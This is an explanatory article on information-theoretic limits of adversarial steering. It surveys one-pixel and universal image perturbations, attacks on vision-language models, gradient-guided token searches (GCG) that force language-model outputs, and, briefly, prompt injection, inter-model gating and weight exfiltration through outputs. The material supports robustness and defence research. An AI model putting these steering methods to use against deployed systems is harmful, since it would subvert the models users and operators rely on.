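# Information-theoretic limits on how many bits an attacker needs to steer a model

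## What does it mean to count an attacker's bits?

Machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs. An image classifier turns a picture into a label, and a language model turns a prompt into a reply. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make such models misbehave, often by changing their inputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace the earliest known cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it.

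An attacker usually controls only part of what a model receives, such as a few pixels, a paragraph on a web page or a handful of training documents. That part has a limited number of possible settings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is how many bits the attacker controls. Researchers have asked how few bits have been enough to change a model's output, and what minimum any attack would need.

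Both questions borrow from information theory. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded the subject in 1948, describes a sender, a channel that may corrupt the signal, and a receiver. Here the attacker is the sender, the model is the channel, and whoever reads or acts on the output is the receiver. The user's own words and the model's random sampling are noise, since they affect the output and the attacker does not set them. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to engineering and kept only the fact that each message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". An attacker's bits also measure choice rather than meaning, so a reply that empties a bank account can take the same number of bits as one that misspells a name.

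### Where the attacker writes

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers partly by what they can alter. Some control the image or prompt that a finished model receives, or a resource it consults, such as a web page. Others tamper earlier, with the training data or the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. One can add to this list the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Attackers may also have query access, which lets them send inputs and read the replies. They use it mostly to learn about the model, and it needs a separate count.

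Text is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, and ten tokens carry 160. The text carries fewer bits if it must read naturally. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters, which leaves the writer free to choose about half of the text. A hundred characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space carry 475 bits if any sequence is allowed, and about 240 if they must pass for English.

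Two kinds of attack on language models recur in this literature. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data that the model reads, placed there by someone other than its user. A jailbreak is a prompt with which the user gets round restrictions on the model's output. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more widely, and call the variety that arrives through outside data "indirect".)

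With images, researchers usually limit the size of the perturbation, which is the change an attacker makes to a given picture. The L0 norm is the number of entries changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. If three entries change by 3, 0 and −4, the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4.

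These limits allow very different numbers of bits. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 entries, each an integer from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change every entry by at most 8 steps, each has 17 possible values (ignoring the cut-off at 0 and 255), which gives about 201,000 bits for the whole image. An attacker who may instead change one pixel of their choice to any colour has 38 bits, 14 for the position and 24 for the colour. The small change to every pixel gives the attacker about five thousand times as many bits, even though a person can miss it and still notice a single bright dot.

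### The measures

A bit is one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon gave the example of a relay with two stable positions. N relays have 2^N joint states, which is log2(2^N) = N bits.

Entropy, written H, is the average information per outcome, calculated as the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all outcomes. For n outcomes, it is largest, at log2 n, when all are equally likely. A filter that returns "safe" 99% of the time and "unsafe" 1% of the time has an output entropy of only 0.081 bits.

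Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It equals the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. In an example of Shannon's, a sender transmits 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips 1% of them. Although 990 digits a second arrive correctly, the receiver gets only 919 bits of information, because it does not know which digits are wrong. This uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, which is subtracted from the one bit sent. Counting correct digits would overstate the information, since 500 would still arrive correctly if noise flipped half of them, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Likewise, an attacker with a switch that sets a model's yes-or-no answer correctly 99% of the time sends at most 0.919 bits per use.

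How much information passes also depends on how the sender uses the channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. One of Shannon's channels has three symbols. The first always arrives intact, but noise makes the other two impossible to tell apart. A sender conveys about 0.92 bits per symbol by using all three equally often, and exactly 1 bit, the channel's capacity, by using the first symbol half the time. Security researchers had already used capacity to measure an attacker's influence on ordinary software.

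KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the average of log2(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, motivates it by asking how quickly observations can rule out a wrong theory. After N observations, the probability that theory Q gives to data produced by P shrinks roughly by a factor of 2 to the power −N × KL. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time normally and 50% of the time under attack. The divergence of the attacked behaviour from the normal behaviour is 2.33 bits, so after ten attacked runs this factor is about one in ten million for the theory that nothing is wrong. The divergence in the other direction is only 0.92 bits, so the order matters. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they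 were independent, so it is never negative.

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). This follows from a result Witten derives, that discarding a variable never increases mutual information. Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so Y and Z together carry no more information about X than Y alone does, and discarding Y from the pair cannot increase that information. If a random binary digit passes through two successive channels that each flip 1% of digits, the combined error rate is 1.98%, and the information about the original digit falls from 0.919 bits after one channel to 0.860 after both.

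The theorem makes points in a system where few bits can pass valuable to a defender. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate that inspects text sent between language models, then passes, compresses or blocks it. Because there are only three options, the gate's decision carries at most log2 3 (about 1.58) bits of information about the text, however long the text is. Nothing computed from the decision alone can carry more. Any text that the gate forwards is a separate channel and can carry far more.

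### Four counts that people confuse

"The attack needs 20 bits" can mean at least four things.

The control budget is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs the attacker may choose from. It depends on the rules of access, not on the model's behavior. Budgets add up along a sequence, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this to outputs, where a compromised server might hide a model's weights in its replies. If a checker accepts only certain tokens at each position, the server can leak at most the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the number of accepted tokens at each position. System design can also shrink a budget. In *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), the model that writes the answer sees only a continuous passage that another component picks from a document, and not the user's question. A document of 1,000 tokens contains 500,500 such passages,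 so a hostile user who could pick any of them would have about 19 bits, compared with 16,000 for a free prompt of the same length at 16 bits a token.

Steering a model to a goal takes log2(1/p) bits of selection, where p is the fraction of allowed inputs that achieve the goal. If one allowed input in a million works, that is about 20 bits, and an attacker who guesses at random needs about a million tries. An attacker who can see inside the model may find a working input much faster. The bits of selection equal the control budget (log2 of the number of allowed inputs) minus log2 of the number of inputs that work, so for any achievable goal they are at most the budget. Unlike the budget, they depend on the model and the goal.

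Influence is the information that passes from what the attacker controls to the model's output. It cannot exceed the control budget or the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and its maximum is the capacity of the channel. An attacker with a large control budget may still have no influence, for example if they write a long web page that the model ignores.

The attacker also gains information from the model's replies. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) treats everything an attacker can observe (answer tokens, token probabilities, visible reasoning) as one variable and computes its mutual information with a flag for the attack's success, in bits per query. This number bears on how long an attacker must search, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker could dictate once the search is over.

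Some published "budgets" are none of these four. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) limits the mutual information between the original prompt and the attacker's altered version to an information budget B. This measures how much of the original survives, so it is high if the attacker leaves the prompt alone and zero if the attacker swaps in unrelated text, however many texts were available. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) applies the same kind of quantity to camera images for robot-control models. It needs only an upper limit on what survives, and at a perturbation of 8/255 the resulting bound is three to four orders of magnitude larger than the quantity it bounds.

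### The counting bound

Suppose an attacker wants to be able to force a model to produce any output they choose from a set of N. If everything else is fixed and the model gives one output for each input, each of the N outputs requires a different input. The attacker therefore needs at least N allowed inputs, which is a control budget of at least log2 N bits.

Randomness in the model changes the bound little. Suppose the attacker has M allowed inputs and assigns one to each of N targets, and let s be the success rate averaged over the targets. For any single input, the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1, so the N success probabilities add up to at most M. N × s is therefore at most M, which means the attacker needs at least log2 N − log2(1/s) bits, or one bit fewer than log2 N if succeeding half the time is enough.

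An attacker needs at least 160 bits to be able to force any chosen ten-token reply from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and ten freely chosen input tokens provide that many. The bound barely constrains attacks on image classifiers, because forcing any of 1,000 labels takes ten bits and a single free pixel provides 38. An attacker with enough bits may still fail, because the model may map most inputs to the same output.

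W. Ross Ashby proved a closely related bound in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using a game. One player picks a row of a table, the other sees the row and picks a column, and the chosen cell is the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in a column, then a table with nine rows and three columns leaves at least three different outcomes, whatever the column player does. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the row player's variety minus the column player's. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and stressed that it does not depend on experiment. It is a mathematical fact about how a rectangular table can be filled, so no new device can break it. The counting bound is also a mathematical fact, so neither a cleverer attack nor a better model will change it.

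### One fixed bad output

An attacker often wants the same outcome every time, such as a money transfer or a misread stop sign, and doesn't need to dictate arbitrary outputs. The proof above requires a separate input for each of N targets. With a single target, it requires only one input, so the count is log 1 = 0 bits.

The complexity of the output doesn't matter either. A reply of 1,000 tokens is one of 2^16,000 possible replies, and an attacker who wanted a free choice among them would need 16,000 bits. But a single one-bit switch may be enough to produce one particular reply, if the model is disposed to write it when the switch is on. The weights and the rest of the prompt supply the other bits. If the model does the harmful thing by default, the attacker doesn't need even the switch. A particular model may still require many bits to select a particular harm, and an attacker may have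 to work hard to find the right input, but this has to be measured for each model because no counting theorem guarantees it.

Ashby's game has the same loophole, and he excluded it because it made the game too easy. In one of his tables, which has five rows and four columns, one column gives the outcome "a" in four of the five rows. If the opponent never plays the fifth row, the column player can win by choosing that column every time, without seeing the opponent's move. If the rows are the different things a user might ask and the columns are the attacker's possible insertions, that column corresponds to an attack text that works whatever the user asks.

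Touchette and Lloyd proved the physical version in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measured control by how much a controller can reduce a system's entropy, and showed that each bit the controller observes adds at most one bit to the reduction it could achieve without observing. That reduction without observation can already be large. In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller, which doesn't know which, can only leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the controller can't reduce the entropy without observing, but with one observed bit it can set the state to either value. If it also has an action that sends both states to 0, it can remove all the entropy without observing anything. Models have many actions of this third kind. A classifier, for example, gives vast numbers of different images the same label.

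### A model with eight inputs and four outputs

A hypothetical mail assistant reads a three-digit binary code in each message and takes one of four actions. The attacker sends the messages and sets the code.

| Action | Codes that trigger it | Fraction of codes | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Reply | 100, 101 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Forward | 110 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
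| Delete | 111 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The control budget is log2 8, or 3 bits. Being able to force any of the four actions requires at least 2 bits, and here the attacker can do it with a budget 1 bit above that minimum. An attacker who sets codes at random has an influence of 1.75 bits, the entropy of the resulting actions. An attacker who picks one code for each action and uses those four codes equally often has an influence of 2 bits, which is the capacity.

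A defender might restrict which codes a sender can use. The table below gives the capacity, which is the most influence the sender can have, and the loss from a deletion.

| Codes allowed | Control budget | Actions within reach | Capacity | Selection cost of "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 3 bits | All four | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 000 to 011 | 2 bits | File | 0 bits | Impossible |
| 000 and 111 | 1 bit | File, delete | 1 bit | 1 bit |
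| 111 only | 0 bits | Delete | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An attacker limited to the codes 000 to 011 has the 2 bits that the counting bound requires for four actions, but can force only one action, which is harmless. An attacker limited to 111 has no choice and no influence, yet the assistant deletes every message. A defender who looked only at the budget would rank this last arrangement as the safest of the four, and one who looked only at influence would rank it as equal to the harmless one.

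The assistant's replies matter when the attacker does not know the table. Suppose all eight codes are allowed, and the attacker knows how many codes trigger each action but not which ones, with every arrangement equally likely. Finding the code for "delete" then requires 3 bits of information. The reply to a first trial message provides 1.75 bits about the whole table, but an average of only 0.54 bits about which code triggers "delete", because seven times in eight it rules out just one code. Finding the code by trying them one at a time takes 4.4 messages on average and seven at most. If the assistant also disclosed whether the right code was higher or lower than the one tried, three messages would always be enough.

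## How small a change to an image can flip a classifier?

Researchers first measured attacks on images by the length (L2 norm) of the change, not by the number of choices the attacker had. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues took correctly classified images, picked a wrong class for each, and used an optimizer to look for the shortest change that would make the network choose that class. People usually could not see the difference. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published a faster method, DeepFool. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, the boundary between two classes is flat, and an image's distance from it is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. DeepFool treats a network as a weighted sum near the current image, steps to the predicted boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On networks trained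 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), the length of the change was typically a few thousandths of the length of the image.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner published separate attacks for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Their L0 attack finds a change with a small L2 norm, restores the pixels that contributed least to it, and repeats with the remaining pixels until it can no longer change the label. These attacks defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop earlier attacks. The smallest change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because a better search may find a smaller one.

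### One pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change one pixel to any colour. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 1,024 pixel positions (10 bits), and each pixel can take 2^24 colours (24 bits), so the control budget is 34 bits, or about 17 billion possible changes.

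The search used differential evolution, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate had five numbers, two for a pixel's coordinates and three for its colour. The search began with 400 random candidates and ran for at most 100 rounds. Each round produced 400 new candidates, each a combination of three existing ones picked at random. A new candidate replaced its parent if it moved the model's probabilities further in the attacker's favour. The attacker needed to see the probability the model gave each class, but not the model's weights or its gradient (how fast the output changes with each input).

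The table shows the share of images whose label changed, for two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Confidence is the average probability that a fooled network assigned to its wrong answer.

| Network | Success, Kaggle version | Confidence | Success, original version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 79.40% | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% | 35.20% | 60.08% |
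| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 31.40% | 53.58% |

The results on the original version are the better guide because the researchers attacked only images that the networks classified correctly. The Kaggle version includes blurred, rotated and noisy images, and the sample contained some that the networks already misclassified. Forcing one particular class was harder, and worked in 17% to 23% of attempts on the Kaggle version and 4% to 6% on the original. On ImageNet, changing one pixel out of 51,529 altered the answer of AlexNet, an older network, for 16% of 150 test images, with a confidence of only 23%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives a much higher confidence of 97.47% because it repeated an early result that the researchers later revised.

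Differential evolution also misses many one-pixel changes that would flip the classifier. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) compares it with concolic testing, a method that runs a program on a real input, records the conditions that led to the result, and solves for an input that would violate one of them. Given 15 minutes for each of 500 model-image pairs, concolic testing found a successful one-pixel change for 300 and differential evolution for 75.

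### A large budget and a small selection cost

Most research on CIFAR-10 uses a different limit, an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker move each of the image's 3,072 entries by up to 8 steps in either direction. Each entry then has 17 possible values, so the budget is 3,072 × log2 17, or about 12,560 bits, roughly 370 times the one-pixel budget.

Under either limit, if one in a thousand allowed changes works, an attacker needs only about 10 bits to select one that does. The larger limit allows about 2^12,560 changes, so about 2^12,550 of them would succeed, and the attacker can use any of them.

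For one pixel, we can roughly estimate how many bits it takes to select a change that works. Su and colleagues also tried random pixels with random colours, which changed the label of 49.70% of Kaggle images on the all-convolutional network. They describe this random search both as 100 trials per image and as 80,000 evaluations. If about half of the images change label within 100 trials, then around 0.7% of all one-pixel changes work on a typical image, and selecting one takes about 7 bits. If it took 80,000 trials, selecting one takes about 17 bits. Both figures are at most half of the 34-bit budget. VGG16 was harder to fool at random (15.57%), although differential evolution did nearly as well on it as on the other two networks.

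When an attacker has few possible changes to choose from, a defender can test them all. At 100,000 images a second, checking all 17 billion one-pixel changes to an image would take about two days and would show whether any of them flips the classifier. The larger limit allows 2^12,560 changes, which is too many to check, so proofs for it need another method, such as randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image.

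### What the best defences withstand

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. A model with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04% under the same attack.

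The highest robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, for a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. A modified version of the model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a better-adapted attack reduced that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the higher figure. Bunzel reports that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models average 53.44% accuracy under attack, and that on clean images they are 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

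Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. They estimated that humans also score about 90% on the attacked images. In the remaining tenth, a change of 8/255 altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a classifier that changes its answer on those images is not making a mistake.

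Models that withstand small changes to every entry can still fail when a few pixels change a lot. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tests such attacks with a search that uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels to swap. The search keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error. The next table combines some of the paper's results with figures from RobustBench. The budgets for k pixels include the choice of positions and 24 bits of colour for each pixel.

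| CIFAR-10 model | Allowed change | Control budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (WideResNet) | Every entry, by up to 8/255 | 12,560 bits | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | Any 5 pixels | 163 bits | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | Any 10 pixels | 318 bits | 0.1% |
| Trained against L-infinity changes | Every entry, by up to 8/255 | 12,560 bits | 67.3% |
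| Trained against L-infinity changes | Any 20 pixels | 619 bits | 3.1% |
| Trained against sparse changes | Any 20 pixels | 619 bits | 58.0% |

The fourth and fifth rows show the same model, trained by Wang and colleagues. An attacker with 619 bits does far more damage to it than one with 12,560. A larger budget guarantees a stronger attacker only if it allows every change the smaller one does. Here it does not, because almost none of the 20-pixel changes stay within the 8/255 limit. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) left five models with robust accuracy between 3.3% and 26.4%.

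Searches with feedback also work well when selecting a successful change takes many bits. In a simplified example from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels, at least 10 of which must be helpful. Fewer than one in 70 million random choices succeeds, so selecting a successful set takes at least 26 bits. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because the attacker learns after each swap whether it helped.

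Detecting sparse changes to an image may be easier than building a classifier that resists them. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that caught essentially all changes of 10 to 100 pixels made by Sparse-PGD, a standard attack. However, Sparse-PGD tries to fool only the classifier, and attackers have often evaded detectors by adapting to them.

### Why many dimensions help the attacker

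*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes can flip a classifier. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε × m × n. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 96m on a CIFAR-10 image. On an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 entries, it moves by about 4,700m, although each entry still changes by only 8/255.

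A classifier can be stable under random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel. If the weights are all of size m, random shifts of 8/255 typically move the CIFAR-10 score by only 1.7m, since the sum grows with the square root of n. If flipping the label takes ten times that, about 17m, a random pattern of ups and downs succeeds about once in 10^23 tries, so selecting one that works takes about 77 bits. An attacker who knows the weights needs no search, and can produce more than five times the required shift by matching the sign of every weight.

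The linear argument shows only one way for a model to be vulnerable, and it doesn't explain one-pixel attacks well. In the same linear model, a pixel has three entries that can each change by at most 1, so changing one pixel shifts the score by no more than 3m. Su and colleagues concluded that many small effects might not need to add up for networks to be so sensitive. Vargas and Su, in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the effect of a single pixel through very deep networks and found that it spreads from layer to layer until it reaches the last one. Real networks are also far from linear when a pixel changes this much. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the gradient's prediction of a new pixel's effect had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the true effect on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and about zero or below on ImageNet.

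A second line of argument tries to show that any classifier must be vulnerable in high dimensions, because almost all points in a high-dimensional space lie close to any region of substantial size. This property is called concentration of measure. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) uses an artificial task in which a model must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Suppose the model errs on one millionth of the inner sphere. Those errors are as far as possible from the sphere's other points when they form a single round cap, but a typical point is still only about 0.21 from the cap, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 3,072 dimensions, the distance to the cap falls to about 0.09. Because the cap is already the best arrangement, only a lower error rate can increase these distances.

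*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) extended the argument to images by treating each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. If a class covers at most half of the cube, the points in it that are more than an L2 distance of ε from every other class make up at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. At that distance the bound is about seven millionths of the cube, so nearly every point in the class would have a differently labelled point within that distance.

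This holds for points spread evenly over the cube, but real images are clustered unevenly. To cover them, Shafahi and colleagues multiply the fraction by the class's highest density relative to an even spread. If pictures of cats fill less than about 1/146,000 of the cube, that density exceeds 146,000, the bound rises above 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at this distance. Real pictures surely fill much less of the cube than that, since almost every random array of pixels looks like static. The sphere result has the same weakness because it also assumes evenly spread data.

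Experiments also suggest that dimension alone doesn't determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels, slightly more entries than a CIFAR-10 image has, and found that classifiers of these digits were much harder to fool than CIFAR-10 classifiers. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated concentration from real images and concluded that it explains only part of the vulnerability that attacks find. These theorems also don't give the number of distinguishable images that can fit in the space.

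### One change for many images

The attacks so far fit each change to one image. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single change that would fool a network on most images. A change of at most 10 steps out of 255 per entry altered the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. In Ashby's game, such a change is a column that wins in most rows. Methods for finding these changes differ greatly in strength. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), the original method cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 9% and 18%, about the level of guessing, while another left it between 56% and 75%.

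A universal change usually needs only to cause errors, but Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for one change that sends each of many images to its own target class, chosen in advance. With a ResNet-50 network, 1,000 possible classes and images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, this succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. Choosing one of 1,000 classes for each of 160 images takes about 1,595 bits, so by the counting bound the attacker's control budget was at least that large. The changes were considerably larger than 8/255. A single change could control more images at higher resolution, and fewer when several models voted together.

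Fort also used the result to estimate how finely the classes divide up the space around an image. If a random change sent each image to a random class, independently of the others, the chance of it sending all 160 to their targets would be 1 in 1,000^160, or 1 in 10^480. If such a change exists, there must be at least about that many separate regions around each image. This estimate is rough because the assumption of independence is doubtful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal changes push many different images into the same few classes.

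Fort's changes work on the images that the optimizer saw. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a change that would work on new images and produce a different output for each kind of scene. They attacked three vision-language models, using full access to the weights. They could set the pixels in either a frame 6 pixels wide (7,056 pixels) or four corner patches of 20 by 20 pixels (1,600 pixels in total). With two kinds of scene, each with its own target output, one frame made Qwen2.5-VL give the chosen output for 93% of new images. The rate fell to 66% with five kinds of scene and 31% with nine. With two targets of 15 words each, the attack still succeeded on this model in 78% of cases.

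The corner patches' success rate on new images fell abruptly when the number of targets rose from six to eight, from 61% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 37% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the success rate for eight targets rose to 51% on LLaVA-1.5 and 58% on Qwen2.5-VL.

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited information capacity of so few pixels. The raw number of bits can't be the cause, because picking one of the 8^8 ways to assign eight target words to eight kinds of scene takes only 24 bits, and 1,600 pixels of any colour provide 38,400. Geometry could be a tighter limit. The model's image encoder has to turn a small difference between two scenes into a large difference between two outputs, and Li and colleagues prove that no change can work if this requires more amplification than the encoder can produce on any input.

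Their results could also have a simpler explanation, that the optimizer failed to find changes that would have worked. With eight targets, the small patches scored 0% even on the images used to fit them, down from 75% and 56% with six. On the third model, InternVL3, patches of the same size still worked on 49% of new images with eight targets. Success also depends on how the optimizer works. When Li and colleagues left out a rescaling of the values it adjusts, the frame's success on Qwen2.5-VL with five targets fell from 66% to zero, although the attacker had as many pixels as before.

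## How few tokens can force a language model's output?

Text gives an attacker far fewer choices than an image does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each freely chosen token carries log2 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and 20 tokens carry about 312. The usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images allows 12,560 bits, about 40 times as many, while the 34 bits of a one-pixel change correspond to just over two tokens. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but must either replace a token or leave it alone. Even so, researchers have used a handful of tokens, and in some cases only one, to change what language models write.

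### Reaching a chosen next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked which outputs a short prompt can produce. They took their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input signal can bring a machine to a desired state. In their setup, the prompt writer can put up to k tokens in front of a fixed text, and the model then continues the text by always choosing the most likely next token. The reachable set contains every output that at least one such prompt produces. This set depends on the fixed text, so a token may be reachable after one sentence but not after another.

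Nobody can list the reachable set for ten-token prompts, so the paper also defines a measure that works on samples. It uses a dataset in which each entry pairs a text with a desired output. A model is k-ε controllable on this dataset if at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs lie outside the reachable set for prompts of up to k tokens.

The experiments used three models (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b) and passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The target output was always a single token. For prompts of one to three tokens, a greedy method tried every token in the vocabulary directly before the text, kept the best one, then repeated this for each earlier position. For prompts of four to ten tokens, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts from random tokens, uses the model's gradient to list promising replacements,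 tests a batch of them and keeps the best.

A prompt of at most ten tokens made the model output the token that actually came next in the article in 97.16% of 5,000 cases on Falcon-7b, 98.64% of 5,000 on Llama-7b and 97.00% of 500 on Falcon-40b. Each token added to the prompt cut the share of failures by roughly the same proportion. This was the easiest test, because the model often already gives the true next word a high probability. For targets drawn from the model's 75 most likely tokens, the success rate was 89% on Falcon-7b and averaged 87% across the three models. On Falcon-7b, the rate fell to 46% when the target could be any token, however unlikely.

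A shortage of bits can't explain those failures. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a ten-token prompt carries 160 bits, and forcing any one of 65,536 outputs requires only 16. Among the tokens that the search reached, the required prompt length hardly depended on their initial probability, and some of the least likely became the top choice after four prompt tokens or fewer. A developer therefore can't assume that an output is out of reach just because the model gives it a tiny probability.

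Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction for self-attention, the component of a language model through which tokens exchange information. For each token, self-attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, and the weights grow exponentially with how well two tokens match. Part of this average comes from the fixed text and part from the prompt writer's tokens. Before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, let g be the total weight of the fixed tokens and w the largest weight that one added token could get. Let c be the greatest length of the vector an added token could contribute. With k added tokens, the writer's part has a length of at most kwc/(g + kw), and the fixed part keeps at least g/(g + kw) of its original length.

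Suppose that, without a prompt, the output has a component of length d at right angles to the desired output. A prompt of k tokens has to cancel this component, and can't if d is greater than kwc/g. For example, if g is 100, w is 10, c is 1 and d is 0.5, then kwc/g is 0.1k, so the prompt needs at least five tokens.

This is a true lower bound on length, which is rare in this literature, but it covers only a single self-attention layer. A real model stacks dozens of these layers with other nonlinear operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues left extending the bound to whole models as an open problem. The bound can also be very loose, because the largest possible weight w is an exponential. If its exponent were 20, w would be about 485 million and the theorem would rule out almost nothing.

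### What a failed search can show

The 46% rate for arbitrary targets is a minimum. Anyone can confirm a successful search by running the prompt it found, but a failed search doesn't rule out a working prompt among those it never tried. GCG tested 768 prompts in each of 34 rounds, or about 26,000 for each prompt length, out of 2^160 possible ten-token prompts. The other 54% of targets may include both tokens that no ten-token prompt can produce and tokens that a better search would have reached, and the experiment doesn't show which are which.

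One-token prompts are an exception, because a computer can try them all. For a model with 7 billion parameters, trying every token in the vocabulary took one to four minutes on a single processor. This sweep gives the complete one-token reachable set for a text, so any target outside that set provably can't be forced with one token. Trying every two-token prompt would require 65,536 such sweeps and take between 45 days and six months for each text, while trying every three-token prompt would take more than 8,000 years.

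Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, sorts a model's outputs into N categories and calculates how many random inputs a tester needs. After ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p) samples (and at least N), the tester has seen every category that such inputs produce with probability p or more, with at most a δ chance of having missed one. With ten categories, p = 1% and δ = 5%, the tester needs 528 samples. If a category has not appeared by then, the tester can be 95% confident that producing it with that kind of input takes more than log2 100, or 6.6, bits of selection.

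An attacker who searches can easily exceed 6.6 bits. To rule out an output that only one ten-token Falcon prompt produces, the tester would need several times as many samples as there are ten-token prompts. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports an estimate of this type for Gemma3-4B, a small model. After five turns of feedback, most of a scale from informal to formal remained unreached. The sampling theorem supports only the claim that inputs drawn in the same way rarely reach the rest of the scale, although the paper interprets the result as proof that no allowed sequence of inputs can.

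### From a few tokens to one

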